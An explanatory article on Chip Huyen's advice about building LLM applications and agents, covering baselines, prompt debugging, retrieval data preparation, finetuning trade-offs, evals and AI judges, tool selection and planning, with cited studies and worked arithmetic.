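# Chip Huyen on building LLM applications and agents, and on AI progress

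## What AI engineering is, and when a product needs AI

Chip Huyen is a computer scientist and writer who works on turning AI models into reliable products. She says she was a core developer of NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building generative AI, and worked on machine learning tools at Netflix and the data-labelling startup Snorkel AI. She also co-founded Claypot AI, which built infrastructure for machine learning on real-time data. Voltron Data bought Claypot AI in January 2024, according to *Chip Huyen*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer.

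Her two technical books on building AI systems go back to her teaching at Stanford, where her first course was on TensorFlow, Google's library for building models. When the university asked her to repeat it, a new version of TensorFlow had come out and she would have had to redo about 80% of the tutorials, she recalled in a 2026 SuperDataScience interview, *What's Left to Build When Software Is Free (with Chip Huyen)*. So she looked for the parts of the subject that change more slowly and settled on system design, which covers how the pieces of a product fit together and where they fail. The lecture notes for her next course became *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022). *AI Engineering*, which came out at the turn of 2025, applies the same approach to products that run on somebody else's model. It was the most-read book of 2025 on the platform of its publisher, O'Reilly.

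### Starting from somebody else's model

Huyen uses "AI engineering" to mean building products on existing foundation models. A foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that produces text by predicting the next token. Tokens are the units of text it reads and writes, usually words or parts of words. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Building AI Applications with Foundation Models*, the opening chapter of *AI Engineering*, estimates that 100 GPT-4 tokens average roughly 75 words. A prompt is the instructions and information that a model receives with a request.

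Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start out random, and an LLM usually learns by completing huge amounts of text. Post-training comes later and shapes how the model behaves, for instance so that it answers a question instead of adding another question after it. Finetuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. Huyen, in *The AI Engineering Stack*, an excerpt from the same chapter, treats post-training and finetuning as one process with two names. People tend to say post-training when the model's developer does it and finetuning when an application builder does. Pre-training takes far more resources than either. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, it took up to 98% of the computing power and data, which largely explains why a few organisations pre-train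 models and everyone else pays to use them.

The book's example of adapting a rented model is a retailer that wants product descriptions. Without adaptation, the model may get the facts right but miss the brand's voice. The builder can write a more detailed prompt with sample descriptions. The software can also fetch customer reviews from a database and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval for short. Or the builder can finetune the model on a set of good descriptions. Only finetuning changes the weights, and Huyen is strict about the distinction. A Business Insider writer said she had trained ChatGPT to imitate her younger self by feeding it her childhood journals, which Huyen says was technically prompting.

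An AI engineer can build a working demo first and spend money on data and models once the demo shows promise. Machine learning engineering goes in the opposite order. A team that wants to catch fraudulent payments collects transactions, labels them, trains a model, and then builds the product around it. The book gives a rough comparison of ten examples and a weekend for AI engineering with a million examples and six months for machine learning engineering.

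The change of order has other effects. Huyen has met successful builders who have no interest in how models learn, though she thinks the knowledge still helps when something breaks. Evaluation gets harder because a question to a chatbot has more acceptable replies than anyone could write down, whereas a fraud model's answer is either right or wrong. Speed also becomes a problem, because a model that takes 10 milliseconds per token needs a second to generate 100 tokens, and users of ordinary internet applications expect a response in about 100 milliseconds.

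Huyen acknowledges that the two disciplines overlap. On Lenny's Podcast's *AI Engineering 101 with Chip Huyen (Nvidia, Stanford, Netflix)* (2025), she said she dislikes having to define things when writing books because there are always edge cases. Many jobs involve both kinds of work, and her example, from the SuperDataScience interview, is a customer support chatbot. Some users will try to argue with it about who will win an election, so the company puts a classifier in front, a small model that sorts each request into one of a few fixed categories. The classifier blocks irrelevant requests. It can also send users who want to reset a password a link to the FAQ page that explains how, so the company doesn't pay a large model to write out the steps again. The remaining requests go to the LLM. The classifier is classical machine learning, which a company might want to build in-house, and the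 part that writes replies is AI engineering. Someone who knows only one of the two will probably build a worse or more expensive chatbot.

By December 2026, at least one prominent account of AI engineering had moved towards diagnosis. In *The Case for AI Systems Engineering*, swyx (2026) expects the engineer to work out whether a system falls short because the model isn't smart enough, the task costs too much, the model lacks context, or there is too little computing capacity. This is consistent with Huyen's definition, but it assumes that the product should use AI, whereas Huyen would first ask whether it should.

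### What her advice rests on

Huyen's answers come mostly from stories. In January 2025 she published a short note on common mistakes, drawing on public case studies and personal experience (Huyen, 2025). Much of that experience is second-hand, such as a team's pitch, a friend's app, or an executive's remark on a panel. She also advises large companies on AI strategy and builds small tools. Her book *AI Engineering* relies more on published work and has 975 reference links by her count (Huyen, 2024).

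Material of this kind can show that a mistake happens, and often how, but not how common it is, because these teams aren't a random sample. Huyen said on Lenny's Podcast that the executives who come to her are mostly forward-looking and that her view is biased towards organisations that move fast. She also rarely sees what would have happened if the same team had done something else, which matters in the first case below.

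### Would something simpler do?

A team once pitched Huyen an app for cutting household electricity bills. The app gave an LLM a list of the household's energy-intensive activities and the hourly price of electricity, to get the cheapest schedule. In the team's experiments, this could cut the bill by 30%. Huyen asked how that compared with running the appliances that use the most electricity when power is cheapest, such as doing the laundry and charging the car after 10pm. The team said it would try that later, but it never got back to her and soon abandoned the app.

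The 30% is presumably the gap between the LLM's schedule and whatever the household did before. To justify using an LLM, the team needed to compare its schedule with the best cheap alternative. In an invented example, a $100 bill falls to $70 with the LLM and to $72 with the 10pm rule. The household still saves 30% with the LLM, but only $2 of that saving depends on it, and the cost of running the model comes out of that $2.

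There is some reason to expect the gap to be small. If every appliance can run at any hour without affecting the others, the bill is the sum of their separate costs, so running each one in its cheapest slot gives the lowest possible bill. A smarter LLM could only match that. Real households have complications, such as a limit on how much power they can draw at once. For those, Huyen points to linear programming, a long-established mathematical method for finding the cheapest plan within a set of limits, which is cheaper and more reliable than generative AI.

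Still, as far as Huyen knows, nobody ran the comparison. She only suspects that the simple rule is quite effective, and the team may have dropped the app for an unrelated reason. The case is a good argument for asking her question, but weak evidence about the answer. Even without stronger evidence, it seems right to me to start with the simplest method that might work and credit the model only with what it adds.

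She has seen the same thing at a company that wanted to use generative AI to spot anomalies in network traffic, at another that wanted to predict how many customers would call, and at a hospital that wanted to detect malnourished patients (which she advises against). Each of these tasks needs a number or a yes-or-no answer, so the natural baseline is a small, older kind of model, like the classifier in the support chatbot. Huyen thinks it is reasonable for a team to try generative AI on a problem to see what is possible, as long as the team knows it is testing a solution and not solving the problem.

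### Bad product or bad AI

Other teams give up on AI too early. Huyen came across many that had tried generative AI, found that their users hated it, and dismissed it, although competitors had made similar products work. She could look into only two of these failures, and in both she found that the problem was the product, not the AI. That is a very small sample, and her better evidence is a handful of cases in which a team learned what its users actually wanted.

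A friend of Huyen's worked on an application that summarises meeting transcripts. The team first concentrated on whether people would prefer three-sentence or five-sentence summaries. Users turned out not to care about the summary. Each wanted their own action items from the meeting.

Intuit, which makes tax software, built a chatbot to answer tax questions and got a lukewarm response. Nhung Ho, its vice president of AI, said on a conference panel that the company investigated and found that users hated typing and didn't know what the bot could do or what to ask it when they saw an empty chat box. Intuit added a few suggested questions to click on at each step, and the feedback became much more positive.

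Huyen doesn't spell this out, but a quick way to sort such failures is to imagine the same product with a flawless model. A better model wouldn't have helped either team, because nobody wanted a five-sentence summary, however good, and users who never typed a tax question would never have received an answer.

LinkedIn's chatbot for judging whether a user fits a job is harder to classify. Huyen says LinkedIn discovered that users wanted helpful responses rather than correct ones. "You're a terrible fit" may be true, but it doesn't tell the user what is missing or how to make up for it. Juan Bottaro, an engineer on the project, gave CIO Dive an account that confirms the anecdote but puts more weight on correctness. An early prototype did tell people only that they were a bad fit, which Bottaro called a bad response even when correct. But LinkedIn still required replies to be factual as well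 as empathetic. A user with no biology experience who asks about a biology job should learn that the role is not a fit and also get suggestions for courses.

The fault was in the text the model wrote, so one could fairly call it an AI failure, but the remedy was product work. Bottaro described writing the criteria for a good answer as going hand in hand with product development, and LinkedIn would still have had to decide on those criteria with a stronger model.

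Huyen concludes that since everyone uses the same models, companies have to differ in the product. Her later experience suggests that products can be copied quickly too. She launched GoodAIList, a small tool that searches the code-hosting site GitHub every day for projects matching her keywords and ranks them. She told SuperDataScience that it drew about 300,000 views in a week, and that somebody promptly emailed her to say they had used AI to replicate it exactly. A rival could copy Intuit's suggested questions just as fast, but finding out that users needed them took longer.

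### Who picks the use case

Huyen describes a common mistake from the early rush to adopt generative AI. Many technology executives had no plan for where to use it, so they asked the whole company for ideas and built them one by one. She says the result was a glut of Slack bots, coding plugins, and text-to-SQL models that turn plain questions into database queries. Employees propose fixes for their day-to-day problems, which are not necessarily the ones with the highest return. The company ends up with many small tools and may wrongly conclude that generative AI isn't worth the investment.

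By October 2025 she was putting it more mildly. On Lenny's Podcast she brought up the debate over whether ideas should come from executives or staff, and favored a mix of both. She had also seen the opposite problem at company hackathons, where people with very capable tools could not think of anything to build. She suggested they spend a week noticing what frustrates them at work, then build something to address it.

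That exercise will turn up the same day-to-day annoyances she had warned about in January. These are fine material for an employee who is learning the tools or building a small one for personal use, but they are a poor guide to where a company should put its engineers. To decide that, someone still has to compare the likely returns.

Huyen thinks so many companies build booking and sales chatbots because their returns are easier to compare than those of some other products. A hotel chain can compare the share of enquiries that end in a booking when human operators handle them and when the chatbot does. She asked the energy team the same question, though here the staff are the baseline. She adds that a bad number can also mislead, because the team may have built a good idea badly. An internal assistant that answers questions about parental leave gives no similar figure to compare, and companies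 that had bought AI tools for their staff told her they could see the spending but not much use.

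## Building an application and checking that it works

Once a team has picked a product, Huyen advises building the simplest version that might work, finding out where it fails, and applying the simplest fix for that failure. When the host of SuperDataScience described this as a fixed order of prompting, then retrieval, then finetuning, as people often do, she replied that no step has to come before another and that the choice depends on what is going wrong. A model needs a better prompt if it misreads the task, and documents or a search tool if it lacks the facts, since otherwise it is more likely to make something up.

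The usual order still follows from how much work each remedy takes. Someone can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon. Retrieval needs well-prepared documents and search software, and finetuning means the team has to run its own model. Huyen's other reason for starting simple is that it makes debugging easier. If the first version has five components and gives a wrong answer, nobody knows which one caused it.

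Huyen's *Common pitfalls when building generative AI applications* lists things that teams add too early. Some teams use an agent framework when they could call the model directly, or agonise over vector databases, which find passages by similarity of meaning, when a keyword search would be enough. Frameworks also hide the prompts they send. Huyen often finds typos in the default prompts, and if a framework's developers change a prompt without notice, the application may start behaving differently without its builders knowing why.

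On Lenny's Podcast, Huyen said she asks teams stuck between two technologies how much better the product would be with the best option than with the other, and how hard it would be to switch later. Teams sometimes admit that the difference is small, and then she sees no point in a long debate.

### Debugging the prompt

Huyen thinks many teams could get more out of prompting. Prompts tend to grow because people see a bad answer and add an instruction or an example to prevent it. Her own have reached thousands of tokens this way. When she asked a model to analyze one, it found that one part of the prompt required something another part forbade, even though she had written all of it herself. In companies, several people edit the same prompt. She sometimes asks whether anyone on the team has read it from start to finish, and almost nobody has.

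Her other example is a tool that researched companies and summarised the results. The summaries kept focusing on New York offices, and she first wondered whether the model was biased. The cause was an example in her own prompt, which suggested that when asked about a company, the model might look up its offices and check for one in a big city such as New York. The model applied this to everything. After she deleted the example, the tool worked much better.

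That is stronger evidence than most of her stories, because she changed one thing and saw the result. It also suggests a simple routine for odd behaviour. A developer can ask a model to look for contradictions, search the prompt for anything that resembles the behaviour, remove it, and rerun the same requests. If the behaviour had come from finetuning, she could not have removed it by deleting a sentence.

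### Preparing documents for retrieval

In many of the companies Huyen has seen, the biggest gains from retrieval came from preparing the data better, not from the choice of database. She grants that the database matters for speed and unusual workloads, but thinks it affects the quality of the answers much less.

Retrieval software usually cuts documents into chunks and fetches those that best match the question. Suppose the prompt has room for 1,000 words of retrieved text. With 1,000-word chunks, the model gets only one, so it lacks information it needs if the answer draws on two documents or the software picked the wrong chunk. With 100-word chunks, it gets ten, possibly from ten documents, but each may be too short to contain the answer or to make sense alone. Huyen doesn't name a best size, which presumably depends on the documents, so a team has to try several on real questions.

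Splitting a document into chunks can also separate a passage from the words that would help the software find it. Huyen imagines a document that defines "the podcast" at the top as Lenny's Podcast. A chunk from the middle doesn't contain Lenny's name, so a search for Lenny's work may miss it. One fix is to attach a short summary or other background information to every chunk. Another is to have a model write questions that each chunk could answer, and to compare the user's question with those. Someone told her that rewriting the material itself as questions and answers, which a model can also do, brought a very big improvement.

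Some documents leave out what an expert reader already knows. Software documentation might list the possible values of a "temperature" as 1, 0 and −1. An expert will recognise a scale, but a model may mistake the values for actual temperatures. Another of Huyen's contacts saw a big change after adding notes that explain such things to the AI. These reports don't include figures, but any team can test them on its own data by changing the preparation, keeping the questions the same, and counting how often the system retrieves the right chunk.

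### Why finetuning comes last, and when it shouldn't

Huyen calls finetuning "the last line of defense". Ready-made frameworks have made the training fairly easy, but serving the model to users quickly and cheaply is harder and takes specialist skills. Other developers also keep releasing better base models, so the team has to keep checking that its finetuned model is still ahead. Jon Krohn, the SuperDataScience host, told her about a startup he co-founded that finetuned a small Llama model because a single call to GPT-4 couldn't do the job. About six months later, a newer OpenAI model could do it. Huyen no longer finetunes models herself.

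Most teams seem to agree with her. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. They found that 70% prompted off-the-shelf models without changing the weights, partly because this approach holds up better when the model is upgraded. But prompts and tests also become fitted to one model's behaviour, and some teams keep an old model running because a newer one breaks their product. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

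The strongest recent case for finetuning earlier comes from Preply, a language-tutoring platform. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes a feature that identifies which of 34 grammar concepts learners attempted when speaking in English lessons, marks the exact words, and judges whether they were right. In the pilot, every request to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 included 3,810 tokens of instructions. The quality was acceptable, but the cost at full scale would have far exceeded the budget, so only a small fraction of learners got the feature. The team then finetuned a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Its prompt needed only about 375 tokens because the model had learned the rest in training.

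The table gives results on 689 utterances typical of Preply's traffic. An annotation counts as correct only if the concept, the exact words and the verdict all match those of human annotators. Precision is the share of the model's annotations that were correct, and recall is the share of the human annotations that the model found.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 67.8% | 62.9% |
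| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, finetuned on raw pilot data | 56.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, finetuned on cleaned and extended data | 82.7% | 85.2% |

The small model also cut the cost of annotating a lesson to about a sixteenth. In one sense Preply did what Huyen recommends, since it started with a prompt, found that the problem was cost, and chose a remedy for that. But a team with a narrow, stable task and heavy traffic can predict the cost problem from the price list, and has good reason to plan for finetuning from the start.

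Two rows of the table are more favourable to Huyen. A model finetuned on the pilot's raw output did worse than the prompt it was meant to replace, so Preply had to build a training set of about 187,000 examples, with GPT-5.4 reviewing or writing them and software checking the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, with no special training, closed about half the gap between GPT-5.4 and the finetuned model. However, a newer model would also have to come close on price to replace the finetuned model.

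The need for finetuning also depends on model size. *Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (2026), on turning questions into database queries, found finetuning largely unnecessary for Google's large Gemini 2.5 but essential for a small Qwen model, which failed 64% of queries before finetuning and reached about 55% accuracy after. So treating finetuning as a "last resort" is reasonable advice for someone renting a frontier model, but much less reasonable for someone who already knows they need a small one.

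### From demo to product

A prompt and some retrieval can quickly produce an impressive demo, but Huyen warns against using it to plan the rest of the project. The LinkedIn team behind the job-fit chatbot described earlier took one month to reach 80% of the experience it wanted and four more months to pass 95%. Each further percentage point was a struggle, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn shares insights into the challenges of putting LLMs to work*. For example, having the model reason step by step reliably improved the answers but made them slower and more expensive.

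The team's progress slowed from 80 percentage points in the first month to fewer than four a month over the next four. The slowdown looks less extreme when measured by the remaining shortfall, which shrank fivefold in the first month, from 100% to 20%, and fourfold over the next four. By either measure, a manager who extrapolated from the first month would have been badly wrong. The percentages measure progress toward the team's own target, so they aren't comparable with anyone else's. A startup building sales assistants for online shops told Huyen that going from 80% to 90% took as long as getting to 80%. Its agent mixed up similar tools and didn't always keep to the requested tone, and customers could combine requests in too many ways for the startup to write a test for each.

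### Guidelines, judges and experts

A team can't tell 80% from 95% without some way of scoring answers. Huyen starts with a written guideline that explains what a good response is, what a bad one is, and why. She finds this painful, because people can usually recognise a bad answer but don't want to write down their reasons. Some teams have reported spending 80% of their development time on guidelines for their AI judges, the models that score an application's outputs. She recommends that whoever writes a guideline test it by following it on some examples, or ask a coworker to, because a model will struggle with any instructions that people struggle with.

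Husain and Shankar would start a step earlier, before the criteria are written. In *AI Evals*, a long set of answers from their course for engineers and product managers, they recommend first reading at least 30 complete records of user sessions and taking free-form notes, then continuing to about 100 or until nothing new turns up. They think a detailed rubric written in advance makes reviewers overlook whatever it leaves out. For example, a support bot may be following company policy when it passes refund requests to a human, and reviewers may need to read a few real conversations to notice how much this annoys customers. LinkedIn's experience fits their account. Bottaro told CIO Dive that the evaluation guidelines "grew and grew" because quality was so hard to codify. Huyen's trial run with a coworker would catch an unclear guideline, but might not catch one that measures the wrong things.

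The next step is to turn the guideline into a judge. Ordinary code is cheaper for checks that a fixed rule can decide, such as whether a reply is in the right format. For the rest, Husain and Shankar suggest that a trusted expert label 100 to 200 outputs as pass or fail for each type of failure. The team puts some of these in the judge's prompt as examples, uses others to improve the prompt, and sets aside 40–45% for a final test.

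Huyen wants people to keep checking outputs after launch. The teams with the best products she has seen have experts score between 30 and 1,000 outputs every day. If the experts' scores fall while the judge's rise, something is probably wrong with the judge. The experts also learn how people use the product and notice changes in behaviour that automated analysis might miss. If 90% of outputs are good, the rate measured from a random sample of 30 will typically be off by five or six percentage points, compared with about one point for a sample of 1,000. A team that scores only 30 a day should therefore pool a week or more of scores before reacting to a small change.

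Preply shows what can happen without such a check. Its small model also writes short explanations of learners' mistakes, and the team had GPT-5.5 judge them. The judge accepted 99% of GPT-5.4's explanations and 94% of the small model's. After human reviewers checked the verdicts, both rates were around 95%, with no significant difference. The judge had favoured a model from its own family, and a team that trusted it would have wrongly concluded that the small model's explanations were worse.

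### How reliable are AI judges?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges in March and April 2026. Each judge picked the better answer from each pair, and the researchers compared its choices with existing labels from three benchmarks. MT-Bench's labels record which answer human experts preferred, while JudgeBench's record which answer is objectively correct. The researchers also repeated some comparisons and swapped the order of the answers, for a total of about 541,000 judgments.

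On JudgeBench, the best judge matched the label 96% of the time and the worst 65%, while guessing would match it about half the time. Judges that did well on one benchmark didn't always do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but next to last on JudgeBench. A consistent judge can also be biased. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, but its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions, so an answer's position affected whether it won. A judge that scores one answer at a time can't have this bias, but it can be just as consistently wrong about something else.

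The study's most striking number needs more care. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement with the experts on MT-Bench corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper puts chance agreement at about one third, because the options are A, B and a tie. But 85% agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%. More likely, the 85% leaves out the cases that experts called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. If so, much of the gap comes from judges handling close calls badly rather than from lucky guesses.

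The study used a single prompt template and switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so a carefully developed judge may do better. Other work suggests problems that a better model may not fix. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which the median agreement between judges and experts was 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. When experts disagree that much, the team has to decide what it wants before any judge can measure it.

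### Testing a research tool stage by stage

When a product works in several steps, a single score for the final output doesn't show where the problem is. On Lenny's Podcast, Huyen gives the example of a deep-research tool, which searches the web repeatedly and writes a report. A user asks it to research the podcast and propose topics for the host to cover. Huyen would follow the steps a person would take and test each one, rather than have a hundred experts write prompts and grade the reports, which is slow and extremely expensive.

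The tool first writes, say, five search queries. Queries like "Lenny's Podcast" and "Lenny's Podcast last month" are too similar to turn up much. Each query returns perhaps ten pages. Huyen would check how many pages overlap between queries, whether they cover the subject broadly and in depth, and whether they are relevant to the original request. The tool then combines the results, may search again to fill a gap, and writes the report. These steps also need checks. A few lines of code can count duplicate pages, but a person or an AI judge has to assess relevance.

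Huyen's later experience with research agents shows why the duplicate count is useful, although she didn't make the connection herself. She had agents research questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and found that a single request could cost a dollar or two. In some cases the agent had visited about a thousand web pages, of which only 20 were different, because its queries kept returning the same results. An expert grading the final report might have found nothing wrong with it.

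Good scores at every stage don't guarantee a useful report, so a team still needs to read some finished reports. The stage tests help the team locate a failure, which it must do before it can choose the simplest fix.

### Does every product need evals?

All this takes time, and builders disagree about whether it is always worthwhile. Evals are repeatable tests of how well an application does its job. Willison (2025), in *3rd July 2025*, calls a robust approach to them the most important difference between reliable AI systems and ones built on hope. Husain and Shankar say they have spent 60–80% of development time on evaluation and on studying errors. Others go by "vibes", using the product and judging by feel. Their main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which supposedly has no evals, according to LangWatch's *Are evals dead?*. LangWatch sells evaluation tools, but it reasonably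 objects that not everyone is building a coding agent. Engineers who build one can use it all day and will notice when it gets worse, while the makers of a tax chatbot have far less occasion to use theirs.

Huyen likes evals but understands why some companies skip them. She describes an executive whose new feature works fairly well. Traffic is rising and customers seem happy. Engineers ask for two people to build evals, which might raise quality from 80% to 82–85%, but the same two people could launch another feature that brings in more than the evals would. Huyen says skipping evals isn't her own philosophy, but she has seen companies do well that way. She considers evals essential for a product that operates at scale, could fail catastrophically, or has to beat its competitors on quality. For a minor feature, she says an occasional look may be enough.

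Raising the share of good answers from 80% to 85% prevents 50 bad answers in a thousand requests and 50,000 in a million, for roughly the same engineering work. The improvement also matters more when each failure does more harm, and a bad answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than a bad film recommendation.

The weak point in the executive's reasoning is the 80%. Unless somebody evaluated the feature, that number is a guess, and so is the expected gain. When companies tell Huyen how much money their AI system has saved, she asks how they know, and some admit that they are guessing.

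Getting a rough figure doesn't take two engineers. Husain and Shankar's minimum is for someone who knows the users to spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change, and they too think automated judges are worth building only when the benefit justifies the effort. The two camps may be closer in practice than they sound. Pan and colleagues found that 75% of teams did without formal benchmarks, but those teams used expert feedback or A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Huyen leaves the executive to decide whether to automate the checking, and half an hour of reading is usually a quick way to inform that decision.

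## Designing and testing an agent

Huyen's definition of an agent covers much more than deep-research tools, which almost anyone would call agents. In a post adapted from *AI Engineering*, she follows Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) in defining an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A chess program's environment is the board, and its actions are the legal moves. SWE-agent, a coding agent built on GPT-4, works in a computer's terminal and file system, where it can search, view and edit files. ChatGPT is also an agent under this definition, and so are retrieval systems, because they can search documents or query a database.

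With this definition, a builder has to consider what the system can observe and change. Giving a chatbot a browser, for instance, adds the internet to its environment. But even a thermostat meets the definition, so it does little to distinguish agents from other software.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on a narrower one: an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Software that always fetches three documents and then has a model write an answer isn't an agent in this sense. It becomes one if the model can decide that the documents aren't enough and search again. In *Agents*, an earlier note on Huyen's post, he had summarised her agents as systems that plan and then run tools in a loop. That summary fits most of her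 examples better than her own definition does. The loop also causes most of the problems, because it gives the model more chances to make mistakes and spend money.

### Choosing tools

Huyen distinguishes read-only actions, which let an agent perceive its environment, from write actions, which change it. One tool can often do both. A database tool can look up a table or delete it, and a banking tool can check a balance or transfer the money.

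Extra tools make an agent more capable, but each one needs a description in the prompt and gives the model another way to choose wrongly. In *Why people think "agent" is a buzzword but it isn't*, a keynote at an engineering conference, Huyen (2025) relayed a report from a friend at a large search company. His team gave its agents three or four narrow tools, and the agents didn't work at all on the team's tasks with more than five. That is one team's experience with the models of the time. Research systems have used anything from five tools to a catalogue of 1,645, so Huyen recommends experimenting.

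Her main experiment is an ablation study, in which the team removes a tool and measures how much worse the agent does. For example, an agent might complete 80 of 100 test tasks with six tools. If it still completes 80 without the calendar, the team can drop the calendar, but if it completes only 65, the team should keep it.

The team should rerun the test after each removal, because an agent with two similar search tools may do fine without one of them but fail without both. The test tasks should also include rare but important requests, or a tool used only for those requests will look useless.

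Sometimes the problem is a tool's documentation rather than the tool itself. If a function returns 1, that could mean success, one matching order, or an error, so the documentation has to specify which. One company told Huyen that explaining how to interpret returned values brought one of the biggest improvements to its agents. She also suggests explaining what usually causes each error and what the agent should do about it.

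### From a request to a finished task

If a model plans and acts in one go, it can spend hours on a 1,000-step plan that was never going to work. Huyen therefore separates the work into planning, validating the plan, executing it and reflecting on the result. Her example is an agent for a shop called Kitty Vogue. A customer asks for the price of last week's best-selling product, and the prompt lists five actions the model can use:

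- `get_today_date()`
- `fetch_top_products()`, which needs a start date, an end date and the number of products to return
- `fetch_product_info()`, which looks up a product by its name
- `generate_query()`, which turns the results so far into a request for the final answer
- `generate_response()`, which writes that answer

The model's plan is to get the date, fetch the top product, look up its details, and then use the last two actions to write a reply. The software validates the plan before running any of it. Huyen's simplest check rejects any plan with an action that isn't on the list. It would reject her own printed plan, which starts with `get_time()` where the list has `get_today_date()`, surely by mistake.

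Huyen warns elsewhere in the post that relying on exact function names is fragile because developers rename functions. She suggests having the model write each step in plain language, such as "get current date", and having a weaker model translate it into a function call. That would probably have saved this plan, but it would also have added another component that can make mistakes.

A subtler problem with the prompt is that its sample plan for finding last week's best-selling product calls `fetch_top_products` without first getting the date. A model that copied this plan, much as Huyen's research tool copied an example about New York offices, would have to guess the dates. The name check would pass the plan because every action in it is on the list. To catch the mistake, the software would also have to check that each parameter has a known source.

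During execution, the software runs the functions and gives their outputs to the model, which fills in the next parameters. In Huyen's example, today is 13 September 2030, so the model enters 7 to 13 September as the dates for finding the top product. But 13 September is a Friday, so a customer who meant the last full calendar week would want 2 to 8 September. Both calls are valid but may return different products. Huyen advises developers to inspect the parameter values of every call and to instruct the agent to ask for clarification when a request is unclear.

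Reflection comes last in this example, although an agent can also reflect after each step. The model checks whether the result meets the goal and makes a new plan if it doesn't. Huyen describes a coding agent whose program fails a third of its tests. The agent finds that its code doesn't handle lists containing only negative numbers, then rewrites the program. Reflection uses tokens and takes time, but she considers it necessary for an agent to succeed. It works best when the output shows that something went wrong, as a failed test does. In the shop, the model would probably detect a missing price but not a price from the wrong week.

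### How quickly do errors add up?

Huyen argues that agents need stronger models than other applications, partly because their mistakes can do more harm and partly because mistakes compound over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, a task with $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n$$

At 95% accuracy per step, the agent completes 60% of ten-step tasks and only 0.6% of 100-step tasks.

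This assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. An agent that reflects should be able to recover from some errors. Huyen doesn't calculate how much this would help, but if the agent repaired four errors in five, only 1% of steps would leave a lasting error, and the success rate over 100 steps would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. That is about sixty times the rate without repairs, even though the model is no more accurate on its first try at each step.

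Errors aren't independent either, because some tasks are harder than others. If accuracy is 99% per step on half the tasks and 91% on the other half, the average is still 95%, but the agent completes about 18% of 100-step tasks even without repairs, nearly all of them from the easier half. So a team is better off measuring how many whole tasks its agent completes at each length than estimating this from average accuracy per step.

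In the keynote, Huyen also suggested splitting a task that is too long for an agent into smaller ones. Splitting helps because the first half can be checked before the second starts. By the same arithmetic, two three-step tasks at 95% per step both succeed 96% of the time if the checks catch every failure and the agent can retry each half once. Without checks and retries, the rate is 74%, the same as for one six-step task.

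In early 2025, Huyen was testing models on her own benchmark of artificial planning tasks, which was unpublished at the time. Most models could solve only tasks that needed five steps or fewer, and most failed after ten. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did clearly better than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. She also cited ZebraLogic, another group's study, which found that success on logic puzzles fell rapidly as the puzzles became harder. Her results fit the idea that longer tasks are harder, but they can't confirm the formula, because she gave no exact success rates in the talk.

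### Can language models plan?

When Huyen wrote her post, many researchers doubted that language models could plan at all. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said flatly that autoregressive models, which produce text one token at a time, can't plan. One argument for this view is that planning is a search, in which a planner tries one path and, if it leads nowhere, goes back to try another. An autoregressive model can only add to what it has already written, so supposedly it can't go back.

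Huyen replied that the model doesn't need to erase anything. If option A leads to a dead end, the model can write that A failed and continue with option B, or it can start again. This answers the argument for making a plan, but carrying one out is different, because an agent that has already sent an email can't take it back by writing a better plan.

She also suggested that models might plan badly because nobody tells them what each action will lead to. A climber choosing a path, for example, needs to know that turning right leads off a cliff.

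The evidence since then is strongly against LeCun's denial. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with newer models) tests models on 360 tasks created for the study, such as stacking blocks, running lifts and delivering packages. Each model received a formal description of the starting point, the goal, and what every action requires and changes. The models had no tools, and a program checked whether each plan worked. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program. DeepSeek-R1, which is certainly autoregressive, solved 157.

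Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings to test whether the models were relying on familiar words. GPT-5's score fell to 152 tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Gemini often recognised four of the eight kinds of task from their structure, so it may have remembered something useful about them, but it lost only seven tasks on the four kinds it never recognised.

Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. At 95% accuracy per step and with no corrections, the chance of getting 200 steps right is about 1 in 28,500, so these models were either far more accurate than that or good at correcting their mistakes. Many long plans also repeat a simple pattern. In the block tasks, for example, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks.

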